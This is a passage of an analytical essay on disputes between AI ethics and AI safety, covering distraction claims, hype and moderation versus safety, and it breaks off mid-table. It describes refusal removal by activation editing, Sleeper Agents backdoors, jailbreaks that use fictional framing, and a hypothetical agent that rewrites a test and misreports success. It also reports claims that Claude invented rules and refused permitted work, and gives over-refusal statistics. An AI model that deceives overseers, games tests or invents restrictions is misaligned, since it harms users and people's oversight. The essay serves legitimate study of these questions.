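Critics have a strong reply to these experiments. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rate each risk separately, so a person could give both bias and extinction ten out of ten. Their finding that attention wasn't zero-sum therefore comes from a measure that required no trade-off, whereas a minister with one bill to introduce this year has to choose. Participants also read a few headlines once, while officials in 2023 heard the warnings for months from company heads and famous scientists.

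Hoes states the finding more cautiously than the article's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her statement is not about budgets or laws.

Attention is most clearly a fixed pool at a summit, which has only so many hours. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 had four roundtable discussions of risk. Three dealt with subjects connected with existential risk, and the fourth had to cover all of democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. Swoboda and colleagues defend this emphasis by comparing the event to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of local problems such as habitat loss. The organisers reasoned similarly, saying that existing international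 processes and national governments could deal with bias and misinformation.

But many present harms cross borders too. Jecker's list includes the exploitation of workers in poorer countries, which no single government can easily stop. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries' focus on extinction intensifies investment in a digital economy whose burdens fall on the global South. If that is right, people from those countries lose out when an international summit spends time on superintelligence, because it is one of the few places where they could raise the matter.

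### The record of 2023

The main attempt to test the claim against evidence is a December 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the safety camp. He checked what had happened to laws, internet searches, social media followings and grants since that spring's warnings.

- President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as larger dangers. In the same months members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections.
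- Google searches for prominent AI ethicists and their organisations mostly held steady or rose. In a simple statistical model, interest in extinction had no clear effect on most of them. It went with more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, and with less interest in copyright.
- Critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained followers on Twitter faster than before.
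- The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after $1 million over three years in 2021. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying by when.

Häggström thinks these results point "quite clearly" to a large net gain for AI ethics in 2023, but says they can't support strong conclusions about cause. Both judgments seem right. The results refute the claim that extinction talk caused the field to decline that year. They don't show whether the field would have done better without the warnings, since the whole subject was booming after ChatGPT. Swoboda and colleagues rely on the same review when they say that attention to present harms has held up, so their verdict isn't separate evidence.

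The record is also old by now. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so the funding of August 2023 may reflect decisions that donors had almost finalized before the warnings. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Newsom's decisions and the Lords' statement came after the review and are evidence against displacement, but they are single cases, and neither Newsom nor the Lords had to divide a budget between the two subjects.

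### What would show displacement

To find out whether a funder had moved money between the two fields, researchers would need records of its grants to both from the same budget for several years before and after 2023, along with the applications it turned down. Totals for each field aren't enough, because an increase in one may not have reduced the other. Open Philanthropy's large grants for alignment research, for example, may have displaced nothing, since a donor who cares mainly about extinction might never have paid for research on hiring software. A public body such as the US National Science Foundation, which funds both fields from one budget, would be a better case to study.

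For a ministry, the useful figures would be how many officials work on each subject and how many discrimination cases they opened and finished. For a parliament, they would be hours of hearings and laws passed, rather than bills introduced, since many bills never pass. Researchers would then have to compare governments that took up extinction early with governments that hardly discussed it, to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT or an election.

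*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. It sets the *PNAS* result against a simple version of the distraction claim, about individuals, but leaves open the questions about institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The result is good evidence against the claim that the public has forgotten about bias. The claim that ministries have neglected bias is supported by a plausible mechanism and the timetable of one summit, but nobody in this debate has measured the neglect. Safety advocates are entitled to ask critics for a measurement, though they have none that shows the opposite.

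Some in the safety community make the reverse complaint, that attention to present harms distracts from extinction risk. In the comments on the LessWrong post, one reader quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky complaining that small modern issues had "derailed" the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. Another fears that people who see a present harm as the real problem will draw funding and talent away from alignment research, and points out that the *PNAS* article tests only whether extinction talk lowers concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi had a group that read only about immediate harms, so their data could show whether this lowers concern about extinction, but their article reports no regression for it.

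### If the distraction is real

Evidence that talk of extinction displaces attention to present harms would not settle whether the displacement is bad. Calling something a distraction assumes that it matters less than what it displaces, and in this case that depends on how likely extinction is and how much anyone can do about it. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, accuses *Nature* of missing this. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Grunewald came to think that people should argue about the size of the risks instead, because agreeing on that would end the dispute over distraction.

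Price accepts that limited time and money force choices, but he thinks this favours studying the two kinds of risk together. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) offers a reason to do so, arguing that the social and political damage done by existing AI systems could make other existential risks worse. If so, repairing that damage would also help a little to prevent a catastrophe. Brauner and Chan, who work on AI safety, also think that addressing AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction.

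Policies that address present harms and policies that address extinction risk partly overlap. A law requiring companies to report serious accidents, for example, would help both a worker wrongly dismissed by scheduling software and officials who want early signs that a model is escaping control. But an agency with a single team of investigators would still have to decide which reports to investigate first.

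## The charge that progress in AI is written off as hype

Some critics of AI ignore the dangers of very capable machines because they doubt that anyone is close to building them. In *The left is missing out on AI*, a February essay in the AI newsletter Transformer, the journalist Kagan-Kans (2026) argues that this doubt has left them unprepared for what AI can already do. He criticizes the American left, which is much broader than AI ethics, but he traces the mistake to an ethics scholar, the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

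He calls the mistake the autocomplete view. On this view, a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, only guesses the likely next word, so it can't think or understand, and anyone who says it will transform society is trying to sell something. He found versions of this view in The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, and the writer Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine".

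Kagan-Kans accepts that language models learn by predicting text, but he disputes what critics infer from it. A model makes trillions of predictions during training, across a huge amount of human writing, and he thinks it probably has to build some representation of the world to get them right. Companies then train it further to give answers that people prefer and to work through problems in steps. He compares the critics to people who once pointed out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. The figure is correct, but it doesn't show that the gas is harmless.

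He argues that people who think AI is fake expect the bubble to burst by itself, so they don't prepare for a powerful technology or work out what rules it would need. The columnist Douthat makes a similar complaint in *The left need sharper AI politics*, and an essay in The Philosophical Salon calls the belief that language models don't work "untenable". The charge has also come from the left, for example in *my cover story in jacobin on ai capitalism and the x risk*.

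Kelsey Piper made the technical case with a small demonstration in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. She ran GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, in a version trained only to continue text. When she asked who was president in 1880, it continued her question as if it were half of a sentence in a history book, and made up a president who resigned. Today's chatbots answer such questions because their makers then train them to follow instructions. One reader objected that this extra training only shifts the probabilities, and that the finished model still predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The reader is right about the mechanism, but knowing that a model produces one token at a time tells us little about what it can do, since a mathematician typing a proof also produces one character at a time.

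### What the parrot stood for in 2021

Bender made the argument with Alexander Koller in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a year before the phrase appeared. As Bender (2026) summarizes it in her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. A language model is trained only on the forms, so it can learn only patterns among them.

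They illustrated this with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. The deception works for small talk. Then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and it has no useful answer.

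"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. Bender and her co-authors worried about the environmental harm of training them and about the expense, which shuts most researchers out. They also objected that companies collect enormous amounts of text without documenting it, that the text over-represents dominant viewpoints, and that a model trained on it can reproduce prejudice and mislead its readers. "Stochastic parrot" is their name for a system that combines linguistic forms by probability alone. Most of the risks they describe would remain even if the models became very capable.

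In October 2026, the artist and writer Salvaggio (2026) went sentence by sentence through the passage that defines the "stochastic parrot", according to which a model's text has no intention to communicate, no model of the world and no model of the reader's state of mind behind it. He defends the point about intention, since a chatbot writes only because someone prompts it. On the second point, he thinks the model has at most a picture of how people talk, and that looking up a train in a live timetable only gives it more text to respond to. He finds the denial about the reader hardest to accept, because companies now use people's ratings to fit the text to an imagined reader. Salvaggio sympathises with the paper, but in Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks* he says he is "stepping back" from the parrot as a description of AI agents and prefers "stochastic flocks".

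Bender and her co-authors have not retreated. Mitchell (2026), in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, explains the phrase as a warning against concluding that a machine is intelligent because it produces fluent language, which people associate with intelligence. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, go further and write that even performing a task associated with intelligence flawlessly doesn't make a system intelligent. Bender has also moved from describing the models to attacking the people who sell them. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* in 2025, and in El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) she says companies are selling something that clearly can't work in the way they claim.

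### Three complaints in one word

A critic who calls AI "hype" may be making any of three claims, and different evidence would count against each.

- **Understanding.** The system has no grasp of what its words refer to. Evidence against this would be signs that a model keeps an internal picture of what its text describes, and uses it.
- **Reliability.** The system doesn't do its job dependably when people use it. Evidence against this would be success on real work, with errors that are rare or easy to catch.
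- **Exaggeration.** Companies claim more than the evidence shows. Evidence against this would be independent tests that match the companies' figures, and gains that appear in finished products.

Each claim can be true without the others. A pocket calculator understands nothing but is very reliable, and a company can exaggerate the merits of a useful product.

### Whether the models understand

Kagan-Kans quotes a paper in which Bender says that training on form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". He points out that, if so, no improvement in the models could change her conclusion. He considers this a legitimate philosophical position, but thinks most people who repeat it believe they are describing what the machines can do. This is his best point, because a claim that no performance could refute can't be used to predict performance either. Someone who accepts that a model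 "doesn't understand" still needs a further argument to conclude that it won't be able to do their job.

The 2021 paper made one claim that researchers can test, that no model of the world lies behind the text. In Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, Gita Jackson complains that Kagan-Kans offers no evidence for representations of the world inside language models. The complaint is fair to his essay, but such evidence exists. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found that they could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that internal position, the model's next moves changed to fit the altered board. So a system trained only on form can build a model of what the form describes, at least for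 a game with 64 squares and fixed rules. That is still far from a model of bears and sticks, and Bender could still deny that tracking a board amounts to knowing what a game is.

Jackson also argues that simple arithmetic stays simple even when it is done billions of times. That doesn't follow, because a brain also consists of many fairly simple parts. Kagan-Kans adds that anyone who thinks people are different needs to show that the brain isn't doing something like next-token prediction. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) answers that people have always described the mind in terms of the latest technology. Descartes compared the nerves to hydraulic machinery, and later writers used pianos and telephone wiring. This history is a good reason not to assume that brains work like language models, but it doesn't show that a machine must work like a brain to do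 what a brain does.

The argument about extinction depends little on who is right in this dispute. Its premise that superhuman systems are possible is about the effects a machine can have, and a machine without understanding in Bender's sense could still plan an attack on a power grid if it produced the right commands.

### Whether the models work

The measures below all count against the idea that frontier models can do little, or that progress has stopped.

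| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, released March 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | About 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. It corrected its method in March, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, and in May it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The horizon is also of little use to an employer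 who needs the work to be right every time, because by definition the model fails half the tasks of that length.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. QbitAI, a Chinese technology site, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had gone on to solve the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. The two scores in the table don't come from quite the same test, because Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, corrected errors in 42% of all its problems and in June cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43.

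Bender told TIME that it would be "magic" for a machine-learning system to learn things that aren't in its training data. If she meant that a model can't solve a problem unless it has already seen the answer, Astra's result on FrontierMath is evidence against her, because Epoch keeps nearly all the problems off the internet. But OpenAI, which built Astra, also paid for much of the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems. A sceptic could reasonably want to see the same result on problems that OpenAI has never seen.

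ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for. Its small interactive puzzles come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. AI scores on it rose from half a percent to 62.7% in six months, which would be surprising if the technology had stalled.

A good test score still doesn't prove that a product works in a hospital or a welfare office. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues made this their subject in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), a FAccT paper. They argue that people on every side, including those who warn about how powerful AI is, tend to take for granted that it works. Officials and scholars then debate whether a system reflects the right values before anyone has asked whether it does its job. Raji and colleagues collected reports of deployed systems that failed, and sorted the failures into four groups:

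- Some products attempt the impossible, such as picking out criminals by their faces.
- Some have engineering faults, such as a poor design or a missing safety feature.
- Some pass their tests and then fail in use, because conditions change or somebody attacks them.
- Some do far less than the seller said, and a few do nothing of the kind.

Raji's group published its paper some months before ChatGPT came out, so most of its cases aren't chatbots. Kagan-Kans and Raji's group can both be right, because he is writing about the best models and they are writing about software that a police force or a benefits agency has bought. A high score on the FrontierMath benchmark would not have helped Porcha Woodruff, whom police arrested after a false facial-recognition match. Bender makes the related point that "artificial intelligence" covers many unrelated technologies. Sellers benefit from the shared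 label, because success in one technology makes the others look better than they are. Critics should also keep the technologies separate, since a face matcher's failures are not evidence about how well a language model works.

Kagan-Kans thinks critics contradict themselves when they say both that managers are determined to replace workers and that the technology can't do the work. But both can be true, because a manager may believe the sales pitch, dismiss the staff and end up with worse service. Bender and Hanna expect AI to make jobs worse without replacing them. Hayes, in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, starts from the same premise, that a technology needn't work particularly well to remake the world. The reasoning fails only when critics infer from it that the technology will keep working badly.

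### Whether companies exaggerate

The case for the exaggeration claim is much stronger. The software benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems, and companies used to quote their scores on it when they launched a model. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or roughly a sixth of the benchmark) had faulty tests that mark correct solutions as wrong, which made models look worse than they were. The auditors also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, which made them look better. OpenAI later found flawed tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind.

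This bears out a complaint by Bender, who says that talk of a model's "capabilities" extrapolates from a limited set of test questions, without any theory of how the system gets them right. It is less good for the idea that the whole industry is a con, because OpenAI published these faults itself. (A cynic could add that it costs a company little to retire a test on which its rivals had caught up.)

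OpenAI's announcement of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results exaggerated real progress. The company said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, and the model did score 99.9%, but in a setup with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, uses the 62.7% from its standard setup to compare Astra with other models, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Readers who trusted OpenAI's claim would have overestimated the model, but the result was still the largest jump in the benchmark's short history, and anyone who dismissed the announcement as marketing would have missed it.

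The companies' claims about productivity are harder to check. A sceptical reader of Piper's column asked where all the new software was, if AI is so good at writing it. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang have since given a partial answer, reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The gap may exist because people still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade others to use it. A 30% increase in releases is still a large effect for a tool that some critics call useless.

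People's impressions are a poor substitute for measurements. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools were from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's models. The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is more worrying, because companies often rely on what users say about a product.

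Critics also have good reason to distrust the companies selling AI. The left-wing writer Matt Bruenig, who rejects the autocomplete view, told Kagan-Kans that the industry lost credibility by spending the previous decade on cryptocurrencies. The technology writer Brian Merchant, quoted in Aftermath, linked the excitement of early 2026 to Anthropic's $30 billion funding round and AI companies' planned share sales. The journalist Gil Duran (2026) introduces *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, his November conversation with Gebru, by asking whether the story of a godlike machine that will save or destroy humanity is a huge marketing scheme.

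Emily Bender thinks progress in AI is hype. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she says that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia tell the same story, since both present all-powerful AI as inevitable and imminent. That is true of some company heads but not of the people who signed the pause letter, who would not have asked for a halt to something they thought was inevitable.

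### Predictions that failed

Critics and enthusiasts have both made forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong. In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller reported that GPT-2 could not finish the sentence "Three plus five equals", and argued that the task was beyond any pure language model. OpenAI's GPT-3, trained only on text, was adding two-digit numbers that year. In the autumn of 2025 the magazine n+1 predicted that AI's pace of improvement, which it thought was already slowing, "will stall". Kagan-Kans notes that three much stronger models appeared within weeks, and scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply in the following year. The magazine also predicted that the AI bubble would burst, but it gave no date, so that forecast can't be proved wrong yet.

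Enthusiasts have a longer record of overestimating AI. Bender recalls official reports from the United States in 1966 and Britain in 1973, which contrasted AI researchers' enthusiasm with their poor results and led governments to cut funding. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In June 2026 Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. That figure is remarkable, but it is self-reported and covers one of the heaviest users of AI in the world.

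These few examples are not a fair sample of either side's forecasts, but the two sides seem to go wrong in different ways. The critics underestimated what a model would be able to do, while Hinton and Amodei overestimated how quickly it would change the way everybody works. If that pattern is general, safety advocates should worry about abilities arriving early, while governments planning for mass unemployment may have more time than company heads suggest.

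### What Merchant and Bracy answer

Merchant's reply to Kagan-Kans is mainly political. In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* (2026), Merchant points to polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, to successful campaigns against data centres, and to majority support for AI laws in states such as New York, Colorado and California. Actors and screenwriters won wide sympathy in 2023 for strikes that were partly over AI. He credits much of this to left-wing criticism of how managers use AI, how much energy it needs and whose work companies train it on.

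None of these criticisms requires believing that the technology is fake, and Merchant doesn't believe it is. In a conversation that the Carnegie Endowment published, he said there was little dispute that AI can write code, and that he would not call it useless. His reply counters the charge that the left has abandoned the subject, but it doesn't defend the autocomplete view or answer Kagan-Kans's complaint about the magazines.

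Catherine Bracy, whose advocacy group TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 labour, civil rights and consumer organisations in California, mostly sides with the critics in *The Critics are Right*. She says many people in her own circles do dismiss AI, and that this is a political liability because campaigners can't build a movement around a technology they have already called unimportant. She thinks the left has gained ground largely because the industry behaves so badly, and that the left talks about governance and corporate power when people are worried about their children, their relationships and their sense of being human.

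But Bracy also thinks both camps are arguing over the wrong question. She says that whether AGI is near "doesn't really matter" politically, because AI is already changing society. This is correct for much of her coalition's work. A rule that gives rejected job applicants the right to an explanation is equally useful however capable the software is. Her point applies less to rules about what a model might do next. Legislators who are sure that a language model can only rearrange words have no reason to ask whether it can hack into a bank, and they won't fund tests to find out.

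## The charge that content moderation is mistaken for safety

When a company calls its chatbot safe, it often means that the chatbot refuses requests for racist jokes or bomb recipes. Many safety advocates think such refusals have little to do with keeping powerful AI under control, and complain that the public and some ethics scholars confuse the two.

Paul Christiano raised the problem in a short post in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. He had helped to develop the training method behind it before leaving OpenAI to found a research non-profit. He argued that solving alignment, which he defined in terms of what a system's designer wants, would not determine whether a chatbot writes erotica or comments on elections. Developers could make different choices, customers could pick the product they liked, and legislators could set limits. He wanted to push for only one decision,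 that nobody deploy a system with a significant risk of killing everyone. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe at 10–20%.

Christiano feared that companies would use alignment techniques to build "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", and that people annoyed by such systems would turn against alignment itself. Some of his readers thought this backlash had already begun. One pointed to Stability AI, which had removed sexual images from the training data of its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0. The new version seemed to draw people badly, and some users decided to train their own models. Another reader argued that an AI aligned with developers who did not share his values would certainly not do what he wanted, while a misaligned one might. A third worried that a few companies could build the same ideology into all their models and gain enormous cultural power.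 Christiano expected competition and the law to prevent that. Ethics scholars, who often write about the power of a few large firms, have reason to be less confident.

Stephen Casper, a safety researcher, answered that he agreed about the backlash but not about treating existential safety as separate from present problems. He argued that present harms matter in themselves and that work on them also produces tools for later. Self-driving cars, for example, need ways to notice and handle unfamiliar situations, and laws against discriminatory AI would create procedures that could slow the release of a dangerous system. He also argued that the safety community needs allies, and he thought its dismissal of present harms had caused far more hostility than inoffensive chatbots had. One reader replied that safety researchers should keep their distance from people whom AI engineers regard as "annoying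 scolds and culture warriors".

Christiano and Casper can both be right, because two separate problems can share some solutions. But Casper's best examples are about reliable machines and enforceable laws, and teaching a chatbot to decline a request may contribute less.

### What refusal training and filters change

Suppose an intensive-care nurse asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller would kill an adult. She needs the answer to treat an overdose, but someone planning suicide could type the same words, so the company wants the chatbot to decline. It can use refusal training, which typically works like this:

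1. The company starts with a model that has learned to continue text and has picked up the fatal dose from medical writing.
2. Staff write rules about which requests the model should decline, and collect examples of such requests with polite refusals. Training on these examples adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that a refusal becomes the likely reply.
3. People, or another model that applies the rules, compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A scoring model learns to predict their choices.
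4. The chatbot writes many answers, and further training makes high-scoring ones more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that Christiano helped to develop.

A model that now politely refuses to tell a nurse a dose probably still has the dose in its weights, and she might get it by asking for a scene in a hospital drama. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 openly released chat models and found that refusal depended on one pattern in each model's internal activity. Erasing the pattern made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The models' other abilities hardly changed.

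An output filter does not change the model. A separate program, usually a smaller model called a classifier, reads the answer and blocks it if it looks too dangerous. If a nurse asks about a dose, the chatbot may write the correct one and the filter may still block it. A stricter threshold blocks more of the dangerous answers but also more of the useful ones.

Neither method reveals what a model is trying to achieve. Suppose the hospital asks an AI agent to repair its dosing software so that it passes a test. The agent can't find the fault, so it rewrites the test and reports that the job is done. The request was legitimate, so refusal training doesn't apply, and the report contains nothing for a filter to block. Yet the agent has deceived its overseer, and a patient could get the wrong dose. Unlike the chatbot that frustrated the nurse, the agent did not do what its designers wanted.

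A model can also pass the usual tests and still be dangerous. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Training on prompts that provoked it taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, and so to hide the behaviour better. Because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, the experiment doesn't show that models develop it on their own.

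### How often models refuse harmless requests

Estimates of how often models refuse harmless requests, known as over-refusal, vary widely. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, up from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of these refusals were on sensitive subjects such as chemical weapons and cybersecurity.

*RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research, including 12 harmless ones that it put to each model five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the harmless prompts 91.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time. Twelve prompts are too few to represent biology, let alone everything people ask, and developers may accept many false alarms in biology to avoid helping with a weapon. Anthropic's figures also cover different models. Still, a company could truthfully report a tiny over-refusal rate while a biologist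 found its chatbot almost useless.

Refusals have not consistently risen or fallen as models have become more capable. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. It also says that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in the company's programming tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but turns down more legitimate ones too. Because Claude Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than earlier models, Anthropic gave its filters a wider safety margin and accepts that they will block some harmless uses.

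The Fable example makes it hard to separate moderation and safety entirely. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to attack a power grid works in the same way as one that stops it from writing insults, but it protects against a disaster. Safety advocates have good reason to want such filters, though they protect people much better from malicious users than from a malicious model.

### Alexander's case for a common cause

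Scott Alexander's call for the two camps to get on the same side, which Häggström quotes with approval, rested on a very different lesson from ChatGPT's early failures. In outline, the argument of his December 2022 post runs:

1. OpenAI tried hard to stop ChatGPT from producing racist slurs and drug recipes.
2. Users got both out of it within days.
3. So OpenAI could not reliably make its model behave as it wanted.
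4. A company that cannot control a chatbot will not be able to control a much more capable machine either, unless it finds better methods.

Alexander also noted that OpenAI was rewarding ChatGPT for being helpful, truthful and inoffensive at once, and that the chatbot behaved strangely when those aims conflicted.

The third step fits Christiano's definition, since a model that produces slurs against its designers' wishes is misaligned. The fourth depends on whether companies will still use the same methods. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes two leading OpenAI researchers who wrote in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on people's ability to supervise AI, and so will not work on systems much smarter than people. If they are right, the method that teaches a chatbot to refuse requests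 will not keep such systems honest.

But the users who extracted slurs from ChatGPT were trying to trick it. A model that writes a slur because someone presented the request as a film script is too easily fooled, which is a different fault from having goals of its own. An agent that quietly rewrites a test is better evidence for Alexander's conclusion, because nobody tricked it.

Stopping slurs doesn't show that a company has good control of its models, even though failing to stop them shows poor control. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4 gave a harmless response to 97.27% of requests that broke the company's rules, and Opus 4.1 to 98.76%. For Opus 4.5 the figure was 99.78%. Per million such requests, that would mean about 27,300 harmful answers from Opus 4, 12,400 from Opus 4.1 and 2,200 from Opus 4.5, if the tests are comparable and represent what people ask.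 That is a large improvement for a chatbot, but one failure might be enough for a machine capable of seizing control to do so.

A dispute in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate moderation from control. According to РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, a Ukrainian news report based on TechCrunch, the head of the dating start-up Keeper.AI accused Claude of secretly adding rules that ignored users' preferences about skin tone and of deliberately spoiling a model for estimating IQ. Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage anyone's work. Another company founder pointed out that asking Claude for an explanation proves nothing, because it almost always apologises after a session that went badly.

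According to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian report, Anthropic's spokesman instead blamed overcaution, saying that Claude sometimes makes up rules during long tasks and follows them so strictly that it won't do things it is allowed to do. Claude enforced a moral rule by deceiving the person it was working for if the dating company is right, whereas Anthropic's explanation would mean that nobody intended any deception but the model still did something its designers and users didn't want. On either account the model was misaligned, and the rule may have looked like something from a content policy.

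The same spokesman admitted that Anthropic had secretly limited Claude Fable 5's help with building advanced language models for the first two days after its release in June. Unlike the company's usual safeguards, these limits came without warning to users, and the available methods included altering their prompts and steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, and it now shows a message when it blocks a request. The model was doing what its developer wanted without the customer knowing. Christiano defines alignment by what the designer wants, so solving it would not prevent this. Ethics scholars' questions about who controls a system, and whether its users can find out, would remain.

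### Who started calling moderation safety

Internet companies had "trust and safety" departments to deal with fraud and abuse long before ChatGPT, and AI companies adopted the word "safety". Google's "safety settings", for example, let developers control how strictly Gemini blocks harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 groups tests of safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty and alignment under the heading "safety evaluations". The card covers each in a separate section, but someone who only hears that a model "passed its safety evaluations" can't tell them apart. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the card over several days, covering what he called "mundane alignment" on one day and the kinds of safety he thinks matter most, such as sabotage, deception and existential risk, on the next.

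Opponents of regulation also sometimes group content moderation with safety. Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Prospect quotes, lists "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the ideas he blames for holding back progress. Safety researchers contributed to the confusion by calling the training that makes chatbots polite "alignment".

Ethics scholars are unlikely to have started the confusion between content moderation and safety. In 2021, "Stochastic Parrots" criticised a common moderation technique. Researchers had cleaned a large training set by discarding every page that contained any of about 400 "bad words". Bender, Gebru and their colleagues objected that this suppresses the influence of online spaces that LGBTQ people built for themselves, where some of those words are harmless or reclaimed. In their reply to the pause letter, they also asked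 that the workers who do the filtering have a say. Scholars who make these criticisms are not treating clean output as proof of justice.

The charge is fairer against narrower ethics research that scores a model by how often it produces stereotypes. A company can improve that score without changing how an employer or a police force uses the model.

Google's Gemini image generator shows how a company can get both moderation and fairness wrong. It drew people of colour as German soldiers of the Second World War and refused some requests for pictures of white people. The complaints quickly became political, and in February 2024 Google's chief executive called the pictures unacceptable. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not always produce the same ethnic group. But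 the tuning didn't allow for requests where a range of people made no sense. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, refusing harmless prompts.

Many ethics scholars support Google's aim, but Margaret Mitchell argued in TIME that they weren't to blame for the episode. Her approach would have begun by asking who would use the generator and for what. A student who asks for a historical picture is easy to foresee, and she needs a different result from someone who wants an illustration of "a doctor". Safety advocates could equally call the episode a failure of alignment, since the generator made pictures Google didn't want.

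### What safety benchmarks measure

Companies could avoid some of this confusion if a good safety score always meant that a model was safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. Several of them work at the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. They used 26 chat models and proceeded as follows:

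1. They gathered each model's scores on a dozen tests of general ability, such as reasoning, mathematics and medical knowledge.
2. They used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the single scale on which the models differed most. It explained about 71% of the variation, so they treated each model's position on it as its capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% the reverse.

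As a yardstick, the capability tests themselves had an average correlation of 67.5%. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
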